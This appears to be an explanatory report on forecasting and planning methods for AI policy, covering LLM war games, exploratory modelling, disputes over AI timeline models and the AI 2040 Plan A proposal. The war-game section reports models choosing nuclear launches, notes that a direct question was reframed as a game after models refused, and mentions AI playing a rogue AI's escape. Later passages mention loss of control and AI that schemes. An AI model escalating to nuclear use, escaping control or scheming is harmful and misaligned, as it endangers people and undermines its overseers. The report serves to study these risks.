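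A scenario is consistent if, for each factor, the states of the other factors support the chosen state at least as strongly as any alternative. Suppose a high carbon price gives low gas use a score of +2, cheap hydrogen gives it +1, and both lower the score for high gas use. A scenario that combines high carbon prices, cheap hydrogen and high gas use would then be inconsistent, unless other factors outweighed these effects.

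Fifteen factors require 1,890 such scores, which is a lot to ask of busy experts. People can check the simulated panel by reading its discussions, which run to more than 250,000 words, and can step in at any stage. But in the German demonstration, the model carried out the key stages on its own. A reader of the transcript may find a bad argument, but won't learn what scores five real experts would have given. The five simulated experts also share one model's gaps in knowledge. Ross and Ross note that a different model could play each expert, which would help with gaps the models don't share.

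In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write short stories about harms from AI in the American media in 2029, then rewrite each one as if a European transparency law applied. They discarded stories that did not show the intended harm, and 234 people rated the rest. The raters thought the law would help with jobs and well-being but do little for security or social cohesion. People also had to supply the list of harms. When asked only for stories about well-being, GPT-4 wrote about mental harm nine times out of ten and never about physical harm.

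Human raters can't read enough stories to compare very large numbers of policies. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced them with a model adjusted to score stories as people had. Members of the public had proposed 31 measures against political manipulation alone, and these combine in more than two billion ways. To search for combinations that reduced harm, cost little and appealed to the public, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better combinations and mixes them to make new ones.

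This keeps the scores close to what people think of a story, but a model still generates the events in it. If the model wrongly predicts that labels on AI content stop manipulation, every rewritten story will contain less manipulation, and human readers will correctly rate the stories as less harmful. The 2026 study therefore reports only perceived harm reduction, and presents the method as a way to choose policies for closer examination.

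### Whether the models behave like future AI systems

RAND left the role of the rogue AI empty in Robot Insurgency. A language model could play it, but would not be a reliable guide to a system that nobody has built, because even closely related models can behave very differently on the same prompt. In one of Touchent's scenarios, with the two sides evenly matched and the prompt in English, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 33% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

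The models were also told that they were playing a game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. A model that launches a missile in a game may act differently when it controls real equipment. A model playing a rogue AI may only be repeating what people have written about rogue AIs. Planners could still get useful ideas from it, such as an escape route they had overlooked, and then ask an engineer whether those ideas would work.

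The games are better evidence about the models themselves than about people or future AI. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists. GPT-5.2 suddenly became aggressive in the games with deadlines, which is a good reason to test any AI adviser under a deadline before relying on it.

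### Why a thousand runs may be little evidence

Repeating runs reduces one source of error, which is that a model can answer the same question differently each time. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single run is therefore weak evidence. When results are averaged, this random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs cut it to a tenth.

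Running a game more times can't fix an error that every run shares. Suppose real leaders would attack in 20% of crises of a certain kind, but a model attacks in 40% because of its training or its prompt. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in an estimate based on that model.

| Runs | Random error | Shared bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 20 | 25.3 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 20 | 20.6 |
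| 1,000 | 1.5 | 20 | 20.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.0 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. After the first hundred runs, more runs barely improve the estimate, though they make it look much more precise.

Touchent found a bias of this sort by changing the prompt's language. When the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. More runs in English would have made the 40% estimate more precise but would not have revealed the effect of language. Telling the model to reason in English raised the rate to 93%, even though the prompt was already in English. Nobody knows which of these rates, if any, is closest to what a government would do.

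An umpire can also be consistent but wrong. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had models rule again on 378 moves from a game about AI agents that broke into another company's servers, using the same die rolls each time. When Claude Opus 5 judged the difficulty of each move freely, about 16% of outcomes changed between runs, compared with 3% when it started from a number in a rulebook and adjusted it. But the rulebook gave the moves an average 74% chance of success, while the players had claimed 59%. If the rulebook is too generous, an umpire who follows it closely will repeat the mistake in every game.

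An average such as the success rate can also hide changes in individual outcomes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the reversals cancelled out, so the number of successful moves rose by only eight.

To find shared errors, planners have to vary whatever the runs have in common. Suppose a fifth of the variation in a game's results comes from the prompt's wording. A thousand runs of one prompt are then worth only about five runs that each use a different prompt. Splitting the thousand runs evenly among 50 prompts raises that number to about 208. Jensen and colleagues similarly treat each situation, rather than each answer, as the unit of evidence in their own data. That reduces 380,000 answers to 151 situations, all written in English by the same two authors.

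Varying the prompt does not remove any bias that all current models share, perhaps from training on much of the same text. To detect such a bias, planners need some games played by people for comparison. They could use models to run hundreds of versions of a crisis and find the few conditions that seem to change the outcome, then have people play only the versions that test those conditions.

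## Running a computer model under thousands of assumptions

Planners can also describe a situation in equations instead of having people or AI systems play it out. A computer can run a simple model of this kind thousands of times in a few minutes. In exploratory modelling, planners use these runs to look for the conditions under which each plan fails, rather than to make a single prediction from their best estimates. They enter thousands of combinations of inputs without claiming that any of them is right.

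RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* gives a practical reason for running a model under thousands of assumptions. Officials know that predictions are often wrong, so they may ignore an entire analysis that relies on them, including the parts that would have helped. RAND's best-known version of the method is robust decision making, which Lempert (2019) describes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*.

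### A model of a testing agency

Suppose a government wants an agency that can test whether an AI model is able to shut down a power grid. The agency must be ready before a company starts using such a model. An analyst begins by sorting the problem into four parts:

- **Uncertainties** are things the government doesn't know and can't choose. A company might build the dangerous model in anything from two to six years, and the agency might need one to five years to hire staff and prepare.
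- **Policy levers** are the government's choices. It can start now or wait a year, and it can pay civil service salaries or match the industry's, which the analyst assumes would cut the preparation time by a third.
- **Relationships** connect the choices and uncertainties to results. The agency is ready once any delay and the preparation time have passed. If the dangerous model comes first, there is a one-in-four chance that the company holds it back until someone can test it.
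- **Outcome measures** define success. Here, a policy fails if the company uses the dangerous model untested.

The analyst draws 1,000 combinations of the two uncertain times, spread evenly over their ranges, and runs each of the four policies on all of them. The combinations must be the same for every policy, since a policy tested on easier ones would look better than it is. The table shows how many runs fail under each policy, using invented but realistic results for this model.

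| | Civil service pay | Industry pay |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 200 | 60 |
| Wait a year | 370 | 190 |

Under these assumptions, paying more makes up for about a year's delay. That could be useful to a minister who has some money but can't get a law through parliament this year.

The first policy's 200 failures depend on the ranges the analyst chose, so they do not mean that it has a 20% chance of failing. If she had allowed the dangerous model to take up to ten years instead of six, all four numbers would fall by half, but the order of the policies would stay the same. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front* (2023), a survey of decision-support methods, explains that researchers in this field list possible states of the world without ranking how likely they are. It also mentions EMA Workbench, free software for this kind of analysis.

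### Finding the conditions for failure

Knowing under what conditions a policy fails is usually more helpful than knowing how often it fails in a model. In scenario discovery, analysts use the runs to find a short description of the conditions under which failures cluster. They often use the patient rule induction method (PRIM).

PRIM starts with all the runs of one policy, here the policy of starting now on civil service pay. It tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the runs, from either end of each input's range. It keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs, then repeats. The early cuts in this example remove runs in which the dangerous model takes more than five years or the agency takes less than two, because none of those fail. The method is called "patient" because it cuts thin slices, so one bad cut does little damage.

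Each cut leaves a "box", a set of ranges such as "the dangerous model arrives within four years and the agency needs more than three". Two numbers describe how good a box is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and density is the share of runs inside it that are failures. Of the 1,000 runs, 200 fail. This box holds 250 runs, 160 of which fail, so its coverage is 80% (160 out of 200) and its density is 64% (160 out of 250).

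| Dangerous model arrives | Agency needs | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any time | Any time | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Within 5 years | Over 2 years | 560 | 200 | 100% | 36% |
| Within 4 years | Over 3 years | 250 | 160 | 80% | 64% |
| Within 3 years | Over 4 years | 64 | 48 | 24% | 75% |

The analyst has to decide where to stop, because after a point she can raise density only by giving up coverage. A government that could respond easily might choose the second row, which has full coverage. If responding meant taking emergency powers over AI companies, the government would want fewer false alarms and might choose the third. Density can't go much above 75% in this model, because the company holds back by luck in a quarter of the cases where the agency is late.

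Coverage and density depend less on the analyst's ranges than the failure count does. If the dangerous model could take up to ten years, the box in the third row would still hold about 125 runs and 80 of the 100 failures, so neither figure would change. The government could also monitor hiring and raise salaries after a year if hiring is slow enough to suggest that the agency needs more than three years.

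Boxes are a crude way to describe when a policy fails. The policy here fails when the agency takes longer than the company, and no pair of fixed ranges can express that exactly. For example, the box in the third row misses a run in which the dangerous model takes 2.2 years and the agency takes 2.8. The exact rule is easy to see in a computer model this small, but in one with 30 inputs, a box may be the clearest description available.

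### What models of AI progress calculate

The testing-agency model takes the arrival date of dangerous AI as an input. Other models estimate such dates, or the economic effects of AI, from more basic inputs.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a feedback loop between AI and the economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks and more work on each. The economy grows, and some of the extra output goes back into AI. Users can change how much computing power full automation would require, how easily AI can substitute for people, and how quickly the economy can build new chip factories and other equipment. The model then calculates how output, consumption, investment and automation change over time.

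GATE offers only two extreme cases for workers whose jobs AI takes over. In one, they all move smoothly to tasks AI can't yet do, and in the other, none of them works again. A government worried about unemployment could run both and treat the results as rough limits. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, tasks that do not exist yet, and productivity growth unrelated to AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) focuses less on the economy than on how AI might speed up AI research. It starts from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and extends the trend to an "Automated Coder" that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The trend slows if computing power or staff grows more slowly, and accelerates as AI does more of the research. The next stage lasts until AI also matches the best researchers in "research taste",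 the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the last stage, AI improves itself, perhaps as far as superintelligence.

The authors say that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Each author gives ranges of values for the inputs, and the computer runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. With Eli Lifland's values, superintelligence followed the Automated Coder within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. In some runs the intelligence explosion stalled until more computing power became available. Lifland then adjusted the results by hand for factors the model might have missed, which moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, and according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it moved to mid-2028 within about three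 months.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a version simple enough to work out by hand. It starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI makes coding twice as fast, a "coding uplift" of 2. He expects the amount above 1 to double every five months, and the Automated Coder to arrive when uplift reaches 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival in spring 2028. Changing only the starting estimate can move that date by more than a year in either direction. Starting from the Anthropic staff's average of 4 would take 13 months and give autumn 2027, while starting from METR's lowest figure of 1.04 would take 44 months and give spring 2030.

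The full model can now use coding uplift, company revenue or METR's task lengths to set the date, and all three produced similar results, which is mildly reassuring. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

This sampling resembles exploratory modelling but has a different purpose. Lifland weights the draws toward values he finds likely, so the 26% expresses what he believes. In exploratory modelling, an analyst would spread the draws over everything that informed people consider possible, then look for the combinations in which a particular policy fails.

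### The dispute over *AI 2027*'s timeline model

The December 2025 model replaced one that Kokotajlo's group had published with *AI 2027*. The older model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI as good as a leading company's best engineers but much faster and cheaper. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model's structure as well as its numbers in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

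The main target of the criticism was a curve to which the forecasters had given a weight of roughly 40%. On this curve, the length of task that AI can complete first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times never add up to more than 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), so AI would be able to complete tasks of infinite length in under four years, no matter where it started. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had also fixed the 10%, one of the most influential numbers in the model, even though they had sampled many other inputs from ranges.

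titotal also ran the model backwards, and it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had himself estimated that AI assistance was speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. In addition, the group's write-up presented a curve fitted to a benchmark, but the simulation did not use it. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead.

METR's 11 data points were too few to determine which curve was right. To show this, titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted them, each with a plausible reason to give some points less weight. The resulting dates for a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never.

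Kokotajlo and his colleagues replied that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They acknowledged several of the errors and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing everything the two had found, along with a few smaller problems, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029, and a single bug accounted for nine months of that shift. The fixes also lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

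They kept the idea behind the curve and now think it deserved more weight. They argue that if AI becomes better than people at tasks of every length, there is no longest task it can do, so the trend must at some point rise faster than any steady rate of doubling. In titotal's view, a task that would take a person forever makes no sense as a measurement. The group's argument does seem to show that the curve should eventually bend upwards if AI gets that good, but it does not show that the bend has already begun or that 10% is the right figure.

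They also disagree about how to use such a model. titotal objects to people basing life decisions on one that has neither strong theory nor much data behind it. The *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* answers that people have to decide anyway, and that someone who goes to law school without thinking about AI is in effect assuming it will not soon replace lawyers. *The practical value of flawed models*, by a third party, praises titotal's technical criticism but finds the philosophical conclusion too confident. Both sides still recommend plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, and a planner who follows that advice will find it more useful to know how a model could be wrong than to know its median.

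### Uncertain numbers and wrong models

The new model moved the date further than the corrections had. With median inputs, it puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 for the faster version of the old model. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
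| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly about task lengths | 1 year |

About two of these years came from new numbers. Most of the other three came from changing how the model works. The old version had not properly allowed for software improvements getting harder to find, and it treated research as if it needed only researchers. A bug also contributed. The authors say that improving the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

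Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right value for a number in a model. Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether the model has the right parts and connects them correctly. Sampling addresses parameter uncertainty by showing how the answer changes as the numbers change. But like repeating a game between language models, it can't correct an error that every run shares, such as a wrong equation. The old model's forecasters had sampled their inputs many times, yet the new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive by the old median date.

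Drawing uncertain inputs independently can mislead a government, as the testing agency example shows. The analyst drew the two uncertain times this way, so the agency was as likely to prepare quickly when AI was advancing fast as when it was advancing slowly. But fast progress might lead companies to hire every available expert, leaving few for the agency. Suppose the two times mirror each other, so that the agency needs five years if the dangerous model takes two, and one year if it takes six. Both inputs still have the same ranges, but starting now on industry pay, the best of the four policies, would fail in about 150 runs out of 1,000 instead of 60.

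Once she has thought of the connection, she can add its strength as another input and sample that too, but thinking of it is the hard part. Inviting strangers to criticize a model helps, and the *AI 2027* critics cost only $500 each. She can also build several models that work differently and test every policy in each, but she should report the results separately. The average of 60 and 150 failures is 105, which matches neither model and hides that the policy's effect depends on whether companies and the agency compete for staff.

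For AI, the choice of a model's structure can matter as much as any number put into it. When Kokotajlo replaced the faster-than-exponential trend in the December model with an ordinary exponential one and kept his other inputs, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. He thinks that, at this stage, disputes about how to model AI's self-improvement matter more than evidence about particular inputs. The structure of *GATE* also limits what users can test. It calculates the investment that a benevolent planner would choose to maximise people's consumption over time. Users can make the planner short-sighted or unsure about the future, but they can't replace it with several companies racing each other, so they would need a different model to study how a race would affect investment.

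### Testing AI policies

In 2025 Jeremy Mangin and colleagues applied robust decision making to British state support for nuclear programmes, in a study cited by *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026). No one appears to have published a comparable study that samples thousands of futures to find the conditions under which an AI policy fails.

Some existing work covers part of this method. Kilian and colleagues combined 14 uncertainties but had no model to calculate what followed from each combination. Barnett and colleagues searched through a huge number of combinations of policies, but they varied the policies much more than their assumptions about how the world would respond. Game-theoretic models of AI races calculate what each side would do, usually in a deliberately simplified world. The nearest thing to a policy test may be the August 2026 version of the AI Futures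 Model. While working on *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project added a simulation of the training run behind the leading AI model, so the AI Futures Model can now estimate how much a limit on computing power would slow AI down. An analyst could next run several such limits through it with widely varying inputs and use PRIM to find out when each one fails to provide enough time.

Supporters of exploratory modelling have proposed more ambitious projects but have not yet carried them out. One idea is a model in which governments, companies and campaign groups each follow their own rules and react to one another. Another is a free base model that could generate tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks would adapt this model to test their own proposals, perhaps with help from a specialist consultancy.

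A narrower model would be a sensible place to start. Nobody knows the right equations for an intelligence explosion, but a government could find out how long its last few technical agencies took to hire their staff, and whether higher salaries helped. A modest model built on those records could improve a real decision within months. A base model shared by a dozen think tanks would be riskier, because one wrong relationship in it could lead all of them to give the same bad advice. A funder that paid for such a model would do well to pay a second team to build another without looking at the first.

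## Working backward from a safe outcome

A computer model can show when a plan for a testing agency fails, but somebody has to think of the agency first. Planners can use backcasting, or reasoning backward from a future they want, to find ideas worth testing.

### Backcasting in energy planning

In the 1970s, energy companies usually forecast demand by extending past growth into the future, then built power stations to meet it. In a 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the American physicist Amory Lovins instead described an energy system he thought desirable, based on efficiency and renewable sources, and asked how the United States could get there over about fifty years. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method "backcasting" in 1982. He used it to find out whether a desirable future was feasible and what it would require, without claiming that it was likely.

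Suppose a government wants no home to burn gas by 2050. A boiler lasts about 15 years, so shops must stop selling them by 2035. From then on, installers must fit a million heat pumps a year. If each installer can fit 50 a year, the country needs 20,000 of them. It has almost none today, and its colleges can train 2,500 a year, so the courses must start by 2027. The planner can stop there, because a minister can order the courses now.

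At each step, the planner asks what must be true just before the condition she has reached. The dates are often the most useful result because they can reveal an urgent need, such as for people who can teach heat-pump installation, that nobody would see from this year's gas sales. The chain can also show that a goal is out of reach. If the colleges could train only 1,000 installers a year, they would need twenty years to train enough, and the government would have to hire abroad or accept a later date.

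### Necessary conditions and single paths

People can reach most goals in more than one way, so the chain usually becomes a tree. An "and" step needs everything listed under it, while an "or" step needs only one of the options. Here is a small tree for the goal that, by 2032, the United States and China can each tell whether the other is training a forbidden AI model:

- Each country knows where the other's AI chips are, **and**
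- each can see what those chips are doing, through
  - monitoring devices, which need a tested design **and** trained inspectors to check for tampering, **or**
  - inspectors who live at the data centres, which needs trained inspectors **and** a law that lets foreigners in.

Both paths through this tree require a register of chips and trained inspectors, so those two conditions are necessary. The tested design and the law each appear on only one path.

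The difference affects where to spend money. Suppose the register has an 80% chance of being ready in time, the inspectors 70%, the device 50% and the law 40%, all independent. The chance of reaching the goal is then about 39%. Raising the inspectors' chance by ten points would add 5.6 points to that total, compared with 3.4 points for the device and 2.8 for the law. A planner who doesn't know which path the governments will choose should therefore start with the inspectors, unless somebody else is already training them.

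However, a planner can call a condition necessary only if her tree includes every path to the goal. If American and Chinese spies could each see inside the other country's data centres without help, the goal would no longer depend on inspectors. One counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary, but a planner can rarely be sure she has thought of every alternative.

### Japan's decisive battle

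Planners can also settle on one path too early. In an online discussion of backward planning, participants disagreed about whether Japan's navy did this before the Second World War. After destroying a Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905, the navy expected to win a war with the United States through another decisive battle. It built enormous battleships for that battle but paid little attention to protecting merchant ships, and American submarines later sank much of the merchant fleet.

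One participant reconstructed Japan's reasoning, which started from the goal of stopping Western powers from breaking up its empire. Japan could persuade them not to intervene, deter them, defeat their armies on land, or control the sea so that they couldn't attack in strength. Working backward had already been useful because it produced four options that a planner could consider one at a time. But once Japan chose the sea, it needed to be willing to stop reasoning strictly backward. The same participant allowed that a decisive battle may have been Japan's only decent chance against a much stronger country. If so, the navy was right to plan for one, even though the plan failed.

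The Japanese navy's neglect of merchant ships is better evidence of a mistake than Japan's defeat, since a good plan can still fail. Japan depended on imported oil and would have needed those ships in almost any long war, yet the navy spent heavily on preparations that only one path required.

The discussion also covered goals that can be reached in too many ways to list. A chess player can't work backward from every possible checkmate, so she looks for advantages that help in most games, such as having more pieces. Institutions make early commitments harder to undo. For example, campaigners who set up an organisation to cut the defence budget may struggle to redirect it if they later discover a better way to prevent wars.

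### Theories of victory

In AI governance, the desired future is usually one of existential security, in which the risk of catastrophe stays negligible. A theory of victory (the term comes from military strategy) describes such an end state and a plausible way to reach it. Without one, planners might try to block each danger separately, like a beginner at chess who memorises opening traps one by one instead of learning a single sound arrangement of pieces, which many beginners find easier.

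A good end state keeps the risk negligible and leaves people free to decide later how they want to live with AI, because the first safe arrangement they find may not be a very good one. The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out hoping that every AI company will voluntarily stop tomorrow. People also have to be able to act on it. An unforeseen technical barrier might halt AI progress, for example, but nobody can bring one about. Finally, the theory should be robust, which may require separate plans for different conditions, such as fast and slow AI progress.

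One proposed standard for the end state is an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The lower end of that range seems too lenient. If the yearly risk is constant, an expected time of 500 years means a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, which adds up to about 18% over a century.

Three theories of victory are prominent.

| Theory | End state | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
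| Moratorium | Countries jointly prevent AI beyond a set limit, indefinitely | Each country could gain by cheating, and better algorithms might eventually force inspectors to control even personal computers |
| "AI Leviathan" | One well-controlled AI, or an agency that uses one, can stop any dangerous project | A mistake in its design could be permanent, and important details are missing |
| Defensive acceleration | Defensive uses of AI stay ahead of offensive ones | Companies may have little reason to put defence first, and it is hard to predict which technologies will favour it |

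The first two resemble proposals from the start of the nuclear age. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to bring the United States and the Soviet Union together before an arms race began, and Albert Einstein argued for world government. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested in 1945 that the United States use its temporary lead to make other countries disarm. None of these proposals was carried out. Deterrence may have helped prevent nuclear war so far, but it doesn't provide existential security, because it depends on leaders continuing to act rationally.

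AI may be harder to restrict than nuclear weapons, since it has many peaceful uses and thieves can copy a trained model. But a country that builds advanced AI could lose control of it, and this risk is a reason for restraint that nuclear powers did not have to the same degree.

Some actions, such as hiring officials who understand AI, would help under all three theories. Others support one theory but undermine another. A government that races to build the first controllable superintelligence may bring an AI Leviathan closer, but it makes a moratorium much harder to negotiate.

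### *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a year-by-year account of one route to safety. In its July 2026 announcement, also titled *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

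Plan A's main assumption is that the United States makes only good decisions, while all other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that would benefit them. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains this in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The table lists the plan's main steps from last to first.

| Date in the story | What must hold |
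|---|---|
| 2040 | People trust AI enough to give it the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons |
| Mid-2030s | Countries pause at AI as good as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment |
| Early 2030s | Companies train advanced AI only in data centres that both sides can inspect |
| 2029–2030 | The US and China make a deal, locate their chips and temporarily stop training new models |
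| Before the deal | Engineers develop technology that shows what a data centre is doing |

The AI Futures Project found the last row by checking whether the earlier steps were possible. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recounts that the team wanted the two countries to pause before AI surpassed human coders, but then realised that much of the technology for checking on each other did not exist. They therefore added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed the policies they wanted governments to adopt now.

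Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so auditors could follow each new chip to its data centre. Inspectors could find most existing chips by looking for huge buildings that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and would trace the rest through sales records.

Each country would regulate its own companies, which would have to publish how they train their models. The limit on AI's abilities would rise in both countries at the same time. Life would still change very quickly. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans having jobs by 2036 or 2037. The government pays everyone a dividend from the proceeds.

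The deal is only one option in an "or" step. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises the alternatives considered. In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading developer uses its lead to do safety work, roughly as in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and Plan S is a complete shutdown of AI development.

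Plan A's end state only partly meets the criteria for a theory of victory. Giving AI the final say over nuclear weapons might prevent a war, but people could find it hard to take that power back. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan, and its authors call it only the least bad plan they know of.

### How the plan arrives at a time limit

The authors expect three pressures to undermine any deal to pause over time, so keeping the pause going for as long as alignment takes may not be safer.

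Treaties break down. The START agreements on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two. A deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 36% chance of lasting twenty.

The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% that a government could use for a secret project. They say in replies to readers of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports their estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same relationship holds in reverse, the secret project would need about 11 years to do what a leading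 company could do in one. The authors' own, more detailed calculation also gives somewhat more than a decade.

Dangerous AI also takes fewer chips to build as chips and algorithms improve. Suppose training it takes a million chips today and the number halves every year. After ten years it would take about 1,000 chips, and after twenty just one. If the number fell by only a fifth each year, it would still take more than 100,000 chips after ten years and about 11,500 after twenty. Plan A therefore tries to make progress come mainly from more computing power, which inspectors can see, and to discourage the discovery of better algorithms. Alexander thinks this third pressure would leave a few decades at most.

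The shortest of these limits matters most, so the deal has to achieve its purpose in little more than a decade. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen likewise speaks of spreading the transition over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. (Alexander adds that a long delay would also postpone AI's help against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, but he thinks this consideration allows for decades.)

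The limit also explains why Plan A doesn't stop AI progress immediately. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He thinks a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person. The plan therefore places its long pause after such AI exists. If the research takes longer than expected, the pause can continue, but so would the three pressures. By then, the deal would be older and any secret project would be closer to succeeding.

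### Scenario scrutiny

The authors think other people's proposals should be tested with scenarios too. The proposer has to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next. She also has to ask whether every actor is doing what best serves its own interests. For example, if a country in the story could gain by breaking an agreement but doesn't, she needs to explain why.

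They apply this test to legal liability, under which AI companies would have to pay for the harm their systems cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between keeping its suspect AI running and losing its lead to a Chinese rival. Liability seems unlikely to change this decision. A court might never hear the case if OpenBrain lost control of its AI, and the threat of a lawsuit would not slow the rival.

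Liability can still be useful in other scenarios. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI, the courts will still be there afterwards to hold companies liable, which gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. The authors accept this, and also that a modest policy may be worth having even if it can't prevent the worst outcome. They suggest that supporters of such a policy find a scenario in which it does matter, then ask how likely that scenario is.

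The test is more useful for identifying weak proposals than for choosing between good ones, and passing it isn't enough to justify a policy.

### Whether the governments would agree

The authors deliberately exempt the United States from part of their test by assuming it acts wisely. They don't expect this to be easy, and *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes their prediction that leading AI companies would strongly oppose the deal. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, objected that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are included for realism. Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

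China is supposed to agree because it is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion about AI rules from the same fact. It argues that China would gain most by slowing everyone else down while trying to speed up, and that the Communist Party would make sure the rules were not obeyed at home. This is a good reason to reject a deal based on trust, but a weaker reason to reject one based on inspections, if the inspections work.

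Even with perfect inspections, the United States and China would still have to agree on who gets what. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, China would see the deal as containment.

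A reader of the announcement raised the related problem that a deal good for China might not be good for its leaders, because a richer population could leave Xi Jinping and his circle with less power. One reply in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is that without a deal those leaders would probably lose the race, and might then lose power entirely or even be killed. That would be a strong incentive to make a deal if they believed it, but *AI 2040* concedes that they don't yet seem to treat AI that seriously.

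The authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Working on it can still be useful. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. If the chance of catastrophe is 55% in that case and 15% under the plan, raising the chance of adoption by ten percentage points would lower the overall risk by about four points. Zvi adds that governments sometimes adopt ideas that seemed impossible a few months earlier, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. A crisis could make a deal more popular, but it could also make both countries more determined to win.

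Kokotajlo has since changed the order of the steps and now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, a president could take the first step without an agreement with China.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions once the deal is in force. A commenter on the announcement imagined how this could go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague description of a new training method, and academics suspect it makes AI more capable. The American regulator has only 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints about biased chatbots and a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time tests suggest the method makes AI more likely to scheme, companies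 in several countries have copied it.

In a reply to the essay, one of the authors says they debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but believe that even a loosely organised deal would be a significant improvement. That may be true, but the commenter's story is a fair use of scenario scrutiny, and a regulator with deadlines and the power to suspend a training method would be much more likely to stop the Indian technique from spreading.

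### Hidden chips and stockpiled computing power

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to verification. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. It is less certain that inspectors would find enough of the chips.

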